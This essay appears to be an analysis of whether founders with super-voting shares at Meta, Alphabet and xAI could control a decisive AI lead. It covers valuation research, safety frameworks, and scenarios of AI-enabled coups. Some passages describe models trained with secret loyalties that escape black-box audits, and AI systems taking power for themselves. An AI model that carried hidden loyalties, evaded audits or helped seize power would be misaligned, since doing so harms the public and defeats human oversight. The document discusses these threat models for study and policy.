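The study's average ratio is the mean of the companies' ratios, so it differs from the result of dividing the first two figures. A quarter of the companies had ratios above 2.3, so Meta and Alphabet are far from typical. The three AI companies don't follow the study's pattern. Alphabet has the highest ratio but only small dealings with its founders' other businesses, while Musk has the lowest and has moved chips, money and engineers among his companies. The ratio doesn't account for how many other companies a founder runs.

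*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) tracked American companies as they aged, using data from 1980 to 2019. Adams and Ferreira report figures from the version published in 2024, which matched 563 newly listed dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches. The premium lasted about six years and became a discount from the seventh. Only companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49 had a premium at listing. Zuckerberg was 28 when Facebook listed, and Musk was 54 when SpaceX listed.

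Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, a working paper that they rewrote in August 2026, offer the strongest evidence that the shares themselves cause this pattern. They start with a model. A founder chooses how much effort, x, to put into the company, and its cash flow grows from that base. He later diverts a growing fraction of the cash flow to himself, for example through projects that please him but lose money:

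b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

The fraction starts at zero and rises toward a ceiling, φ, at a speed that depends on τ. If every share has one vote, investors will dismiss him once his work is done. He expects this and works less. With super-voting shares he keeps his job and his private benefits, so he works harder. Investors therefore receive more cash under super-voting shares only while

1 − b(t) > x(one vote) / x(ten votes)

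If the founder works 20 percent harder with super-voting shares, investors come out ahead until he diverts a sixth of the cash flow.

Kim and colleagues tested this on data from 1971 to 2022, comparing about 230 companies that adopted dual-class shares and about 350 that abolished them with companies that did neither. Adopting dual-class shares raised q by 0.21 in the first year, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten years. Adopters also produced more patents, and that increase lasted.

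The two studies agree that the benefit fades but draw different lessons about time limits. Cremers and colleagues favor limits that take effect no sooner than seven years after listing. Kim and colleagues found that abolishing super-voting shares usually lowered a company's value at first, but had no visible effect at companies that had a time limit or a similar expiry rule. They think founders who expected to lose control had invested less effort from the start. A simpler explanation may be that the share price already reflected the expiry rule, which investors knew about in advance.

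Super-voting shares do not seem to keep the average chief executive in office longer. Adams and Ferreira found no difference in tenure among 3,290 companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. They also review a 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which found that boards at 79 dual-class companies replaced about 7 percent of chief executives a year, nearly the same rate as at similar companies with one class of stock. Adams and Ferreira also cite research showing that in nearly 60 percent of dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes. Averages from such companies are weak evidence about Zuckerberg, who has led Meta for 22 years.

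### Why the studies leave out everyone else

All of these studies are about how super-voting shares affect other shareholders. Corporate governance scholars have mostly worried about managers who serve themselves at investors' expense, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes. Share prices are also easy to obtain and compare, while the harm a company does to outsiders has no comparable daily measure.

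A high share price can even reflect such harm. If a company saved money by skipping safety tests and other people were harmed as a result, its profits and its q would rise. Past data also don't include a disaster caused by very capable AI, because none has happened. Adams and Ferreira end by asking whether founders' power will "spill beyond the boundaries of their roles and the firm", and leave the answer to future research. Davis (2026) has no doubt that it will, and in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* treats uncontested founder control as a threat to democracy as well as to pensions.

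### Can a secure founder afford to be careful?

Super-voting shares might make AI safer. Pausing a training run costs money and may let a rival get ahead, and a chief executive without them could lose his job for doing it. If a pause cut Meta's market value by $50 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $6.7 billion on paper, but his votes would let him keep his job.

The same numbers also support a case against founder control. A reckless release that cut Meta's value by $50 billion would also cost Zuckerberg $6.7 billion and leave him in charge. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder-CEO may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that exposes the company to excessive risk. Super-voting shares let a founder keep control whether he is cautious or reckless, so the result depends on what the founder wants and on what investors would otherwise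 have demanded.

Investors have so far demanded little on safety. Most of Alphabet's and Meta's outside shareholders voted against the 2026 shareholder proposals on AI. Their main complaint about Meta's AI program has been its cost, so Zuckerberg's ability to overrule them sped up AI development there.

### The three companies' safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta and xAI promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within those limits. They were to publish their plans by February 2025. The table describes the versions they published in 2025.

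| Company | First full version | Main dangers covered | Notable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research or resists control | Reviews safety before release and, for some research abilities, before wide internal use |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stops development if a model poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce |
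| xAI | August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Deploys only if the model lies less than half the time on a test of honesty |

Google is the only one of the three companies whose safety reviews cover some models used only internally, which matters most if AI starts to improve itself. Meta's promise to stop is stronger on paper, but Meta decides whether a risk is critical. xAI's honesty limit is very weak because a model could lie in four out of ten tests and still pass.

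The companies have not always kept to their own schedules. xAI had published only a draft of its safety framework by the February 2025 deadline agreed in Seoul, and it released Grok 4 that July but did not publish a safety report for it until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

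Two nonprofits rated these efforts in 2025. SaferAI, a French group, scored the companies' risk management. Later, in December, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to superintelligence, published grades from a panel of outside experts.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
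| xAI | D | 18% |

No company scored above a D in the institute's category for preventing loss of control over superhuman AI. Both ratings came before Zuckerberg's plan for a board committee on releases and Google's reorganization of its AI lab. They also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

### Pauses and delays

The clearest case of restraint at the three companies came from Google. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. Its executives told staff that December that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. Within weeks, Page and Brin were reviewing plans to catch up, and Google released its own chatbot in March 2023. The founders had voting control throughout, which protected Google from investors but did not remove the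 pressure to compete with OpenAI.

There is no public record of Meta, Alphabet or xAI halting the training of a leading model because it had become too dangerous, but there are smaller cases of restrictions on AI products. Meta withheld a speech generator called Voicebox in 2023 because people might misuse it. Google and X restricted products that were already in use. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people for about six months in 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026 only after a public outcry.

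Musk's history is a direct test of the argument. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he founded xAI the same month. In his July 2026 interview he said of AI that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it" (transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He also said he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, and could either be sad about its acceleration or "join the club".

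Musk was talking about AI in general. He could stop xAI's own work, and no investor could prevent him. His answer suggests that competition constrains him more than shareholders do. He did propose a delay in which leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, would spend a week or two inspecting each other's models before release. The Economist reports that under his plan the laboratories would warn the American and Chinese governments of any danger. The plan would slow xAI and its rivals equally.

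### What so few companies can show

Meta and xAI, where the founder is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, got the two lowest of the five grades from the Future of Life Institute. If founder control had nothing to do with safety, those two companies would still take the bottom two places by chance about one time in ten. SaferAI's scores don't show the same pattern, because SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher than Google.

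Many other differences between the companies could explain the grades. xAI was less than three years old and still private. DeepMind's founders cared about safety before Google bought it. Meta had published the weights of its models, which raters may consider risky in itself. Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest, are also led by co-founders, but a trust had a say in choosing Anthropic's directors and a nonprofit foundation had a say in choosing OpenAI's. People worried about AI risk may also prefer to work at particular companies, so a good grade may reflect who joined rather than who controls the votes. Comparing Meta, Alphabet and xAI with one another cannot show the effect of founder control, because founders control all three.

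Comparing one company before and after a founder took control avoids some of these problems. Twitter was a listed company with one vote per share until Musk bought it in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that the company had since cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent worldwide and its safety engineers by 80 percent. Musk cut about 80 percent of the whole workforce, so safety engineers were cut at about the same rate as other employees, and trust and safety staff as a whole at a lower rate. This weakens the case that the safety cuts were reckless.

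## Would a decisive AI lead belong to the founders?

Studies of super-voting shares compare ordinary companies in ordinary times. They do not cover a company that pulls far ahead of every other AI developer during a takeoff. The claim that such a lead would in effect belong to a founder rests on five premises:

1. Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX gains a takeoff lead.
2. The lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
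3. The founder has operational command of the AI systems behind it.
4. Nobody interrupts him in time.
5. The AI systems do what he tells them.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an even chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 3 percent. Nobody knows the real odds, but one doubtful premise is enough to make the conclusion doubtful. Even if a premise fails, the lead could still be dangerous, because it may pass to a rival, the company's staff, a government or the AI systems themselves.

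### Where the three companies stand

Google is close behind the leaders, and Meta and xAI are further back. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability into one score. When the company introduced the current version on October 27, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50.

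The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google held first place for less than three weeks. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Developer | Best model tested | Intelligence Index | As of |
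|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | First place | November 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | November 17 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November 17 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | October 27 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50 at most | October 27 |

Meta had looked much stronger two weeks before the new version of the index. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the old version, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The harder tests in the new version lowered its rank, though it still had the best result on one of the nine tests. On long office assignments, Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon.

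xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, was near the front in August. Grok 4.6 then scored 61 on an older version of the index, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company's own comparison has it 20 points behind an Anthropic model on a test of terminal work that takes many hours, but ahead on electrical engineering and legal work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

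None of the three companies had a takeoff lead by these measures, though Google is close enough that it could gain one. Public rankings can also miss a lead because they cover only models that companies let outsiders test. In a takeoff, the most important models would probably be those doing research inside the company, and rivals might learn of them late.

### From a lead to dominance

How much a head start is worth depends on the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

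At that pace, a developer three weeks ahead of its closest rival has models that can handle tasks about 14 percent longer. With a three-month lead, the tasks are 1.8 times as long, and with a one-year lead, ten times as long. Task length doesn't measure power over rivals or governments.

These ratios stay fixed as long as the doubling time does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth itself speeds up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when both competitors follow the same path. Suppose that capability follows the curve 1/(D − t), which shoots upward as the time t approaches some date D. If the follower is r months from D and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

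r / (r − L)

With a one-month lead, the leader is 1.09 times as capable when the follower is a year from D, twice as capable when the follower is two months away, and eleven times as capable at 1.1 months. A shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would eventually slow this growth and let the follower catch up. The leader would therefore have to gain something lasting before the gap closed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader could lock up mineral supplies or sites for power generation before others saw their value.

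Many people expect rivals to catch up before any lead becomes decisive. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and thieves can copy a model's weights. First place on the Intelligence Index changed twice in three weeks, which fits Zuckerberg's remark that labs absorb each other's innovations within months.

Models that anyone can download are a less encouraging sign. The best of them trailed the leader by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's new index, compared with 3 on the old one, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The best model with released weights trailed by 26 points. The wider gap on the new index may partly reflect its greater use of private questions, which models can't have seen in training. The large gap suggests that outsiders without a leading lab's resources copy more slowly than the leading labs copy one another.

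### When a leader needs fewer people

Even if a company gained an overwhelming lead, its founder would still need people to carry out his orders, and they could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines what happens when AI can replace those people. Anyone who has seized a state has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians. If AI systems do their work, a small group, or even one person, could seize a state without their consent.

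A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If an order needs n people and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − p)^n

If each person has a 2 percent chance of refusing an order, a hundred people will all comply about 13 percent of the time, and five people will all comply about 90 percent of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, since one resignation can encourage others, as at OpenAI in 2023. A leader can also replace people who refuse. Both effects matter less as the number of people falls.

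Davidson and his co-authors also worry that AI workers could be loyal to one leader and carry out orders that a human employee might reject or report. This loyalty could be secret, so that a model appeared to serve everyone while favoring whoever had tampered with its training. The danger grows if one group has exclusive access to abilities such as planning, hacking or designing weapons, because nobody else could then detect or resist what it was doing.

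Their report covers heads of state and military commanders as well as company executives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use only internally, gives a hypothetical example in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without oversight, they begin using it to consolidate power. The scenario doesn't require super-voting shares.

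Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models that refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer's executives. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, security that stops a few insiders from secretly altering a model, and more openness about what the strongest models can do. They want several independent groups to have access to powerful capabilities. They say governments should require such measures and ensure that their own military systems obey the law and don't depend on a single supplier.

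Some of these safeguards conflict with other goals. Giving more groups access to a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks makes a monopoly less likely but gives criminals more places to steal it from. Government oversight helps restrain a company's founder but gives more power to a president, who could also attempt an AI-enabled coup. A skeptic can add that no company has come close to seizing a state, so the theory is untested.

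Audits may also be weaker than the proposal needs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors working from outside the models mostly missed hidden loyalties deliberately built into them, while checks of the training data were reliable.

Zuckerberg and Musk could resist most of these safeguards because each can replace directors who try to enforce them. A rule that no single person may direct the strongest model would work better against them if a government or an outside auditor could enforce it.

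### The emails of 2017

Some of Musk's colleagues raised this worry eight years before that research. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was a major donor. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a company that could raise billions of dollars for computers, and they spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50 to 60 percent of the stock, according to messages that OpenAI (2024) published while he was suing it. In a September 13 email, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of twelve, or sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. He would appoint four of the sixteen, the least influence he said he was comfortable with. He added that the founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board really opposed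 them.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, answered a week later in a letter titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. He had told them he did not want it, but the negotiation had convinced them it was extremely important to him. They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he said he hated the job. They feared he would keep control as the technology got closer, whatever he intended at the time.

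They objected mainly to the structure rather than to Musk's character. They thought it unwise to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when they could design one that ruled this out. They also said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship at Google. In the same letter, they questioned Sam Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive.

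Musk replied that afternoon that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left its board in February 2018. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and wanted to win its lawsuit with Musk, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same passage on absolute control from the court case.

Musk's later companies partly support the prediction. In 2017 he proposed a board on which his influence would shrink to a quarter, but at SpaceX he can veto his own dismissal. He justifies that veto by the Mars project, and nothing in the charter reduces his control as Grok improves.

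Staff might be able to take the lead away from a founder by leaving. Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build general AI. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave. OpenAI still needed hundreds of people to build its next model, though. If AI did most of the research, the work might continue without the staff who left.

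### Interrupting a founder

A founder with voting control can act faster than almost anyone who wants to stop him. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can handle would grow by the time each step to stop him was complete, if METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued.

| Step | Time needed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Founder changes a chatbot's instructions | Hours | Negligible |
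| Founder signs a written consent at Meta | One day | Under 1% |
| Shareholders meet at Alphabet after the minimum notice | 10 days | 7% |
| Delaware court hears a request to block Meta's share plan | About 10 weeks from the lawsuit | 1.6 times |
| Delaware court tries the same case | About 6 months | 3 times |
| Shareholders wait for the next annual meeting | Up to a year | 10 times |
| Suit over Facebook's handling of user data ends | 7 years | Over 20 doublings |

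The last row shows why a suit for damages is no remedy in a takeoff, though it isn't a forecast. A Delaware judge can act within days if a plaintiff asks for an emergency order, so a court could move faster than it did on Meta's share plan. But the plaintiffs in that case had a public filing to object to, whereas shareholders might have nothing to take to court if a founder redirected a model inside his company.

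If capability doubled every two weeks, it would double five times between a lawsuit and a hearing ten weeks later, leaving the newest model about thirty times as capable as the one in the complaint. An annual shareholder meeting would be too infrequent to serve as a check.

Staff can act faster than any of these institutions. OpenAI's employees got Altman back in five days. A power company or cloud provider can also act faster by cutting off service, though Meta, Google and SpaceX run much of their own infrastructure. The government is the most powerful outsider.

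### What a government could do

American presidents have seized private businesses overnight. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills at midnight to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who seized a data center could expect the same legal challenge, but eight weeks might be long enough to copy the AI model weights or shut the systems down.

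The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents a firmer legal basis, letting them require companies to put defense contracts first. President Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

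The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to addressing the problem of a founder who keeps a model to himself. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Requiring approval before release would help much less, because a founder could use a model internally without seeking approval. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at METR's estimated pace, AI would by then handle tasks about 32 times as long.

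Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not let the state take command of a model.

Some people expect the state to take over an AI company long before the company could dominate it, because a government can locate data centers and cut their power, and would not knowingly let a company become stronger than its army. This is the best reason to doubt that a decisive advantage would stay with a founder. But it assumes that officials would learn of the lead in time and understand it, and that they would want to stop the founder instead of working with him. Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government intermediate versions of models would help with the first assumption.

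A seizure would also only transfer the power. A president who controlled the leading AI systems would have the advantage people fear in a founder, and would also command an army. Elections and courts constrain a president more than shareholders constrain Musk, but they work slowly too.

### Whether the AI systems would obey

Founders already have trouble getting exactly what they want from their models. Grok searched for Musk's opinions without anyone telling it to, and instructions meant to move its political answers to the right moved about a third of them to the left. These were minor failures in a chatbot, but a founder who relied on AI in place of staff would need it to carry out long, complicated orders with few people around to notice mistakes.

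A developer could also train its models to refuse such orders. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A founder could order the company to retrain its models to comply, but he would need engineers to do it, and they could refuse or warn others.

The more frightening possibility is that the systems would pursue goals of their own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of competing views, describes an "extinction doctrine" whose supporters believe that superintelligence is possible and may arrive soon, and that a system not built to respect human values could cause catastrophe or human extinction. They tend to accept that AI research will speed up dramatically once AI automates it, so they agree with much of the case for a takeoff lead. But they think the leading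 company would lose control of its AI.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the 2025 report on the forum LessWrong, argued that an attempted coup would make it easier for disloyal AI systems to take power for themselves. A person trying to seize power with AI would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. The commenter added that if AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, that would at least be a sign that it was obedient.

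The argument is plausible because the employees who might refuse a founder's order are also the ones who would notice a model misbehaving. But it might not discourage him. He might trust his models because they had obeyed in every test, and find out he was wrong only after he had dismissed the employees.

### Zuckerberg

The weakest premise in the case for Zuckerberg is that Meta gains a takeoff lead. Its best model ranks below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the current index, and its plan to raise money by selling non-voting stock is on hold. But he can keep paying for new attempts even if investors object.

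If Meta got a large lead, Zuckerberg would control it immediately. It is less clear how Meta would turn that lead into dominance. More than 3 billion people use its apps every day, so it could influence what people read and buy, but it has no weapons or launch vehicles and depends on other companies for many of its chips. A government could also take action against its data centers. Zuckerberg has promised to direct most of Meta's AI toward people's own goals, which would spread the advantage beyond Meta, but nobody outside the company could hold him to that promise.

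### Musk

Musk is even less likely to gain a lead in the near future. All eleven of his xAI co-founders have left, and Grok trails the leaders, two of which, Anthropic and Google, rent chips from SpaceX. He could catch up by buying a competitor. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board turned the offer down. He could also take back the chips Anthropic rents, though not immediately.

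The rest of the argument is stronger for Musk than for the other founders, because his directors can't remove him even briefly. SpaceX also owns most of the working satellites in orbit and launches military payloads, and Tesla is developing robots, so Musk could do more in the physical world with an AI lead than Zuckerberg could.

Musk has already made a military decision about Starlink. In September 2023 he wrote on X that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to extend the service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Russia kept its Black Sea fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He made the decision as the head of a private company, and neither shareholders nor voters had a say.

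Musk is also the founder whom the American government could hurt most directly, because SpaceX needs federal licenses for its launches and radio frequencies. But the government also depends on SpaceX. On June 5, 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Neither man carried out his threat, so the episode doesn't show who would win a serious fight.

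### Page and Brin

Alphabet is the most likely of the three to gain a takeoff lead. Google had the top-ranked model for part of the autumn, designs its own AI chips and needs outside shareholders' money less than Meta does. The case that this lead would belong to Page and Brin is weak on command, because Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would be in charge of the models when it appeared and neither founder could give Google's engineers a binding order.

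Page and Brin could replace them only by acting together, which would be slow, but Pichai might do what the founders wanted without a vote. Brin is also regularly at the lab, so he could learn of a lead long before other shareholders.

The founders' votes and influence work only if other people comply. A new chief executive can normally take over because employees and computer systems accept whoever the board appoints. If Google had AI systems loyal to one executive, or to a few people with access to the weights, the founders could win the vote and appoint a successor whom the systems would not obey. The founders would be legally in the right but would need the police or the courts to enforce the appointment.
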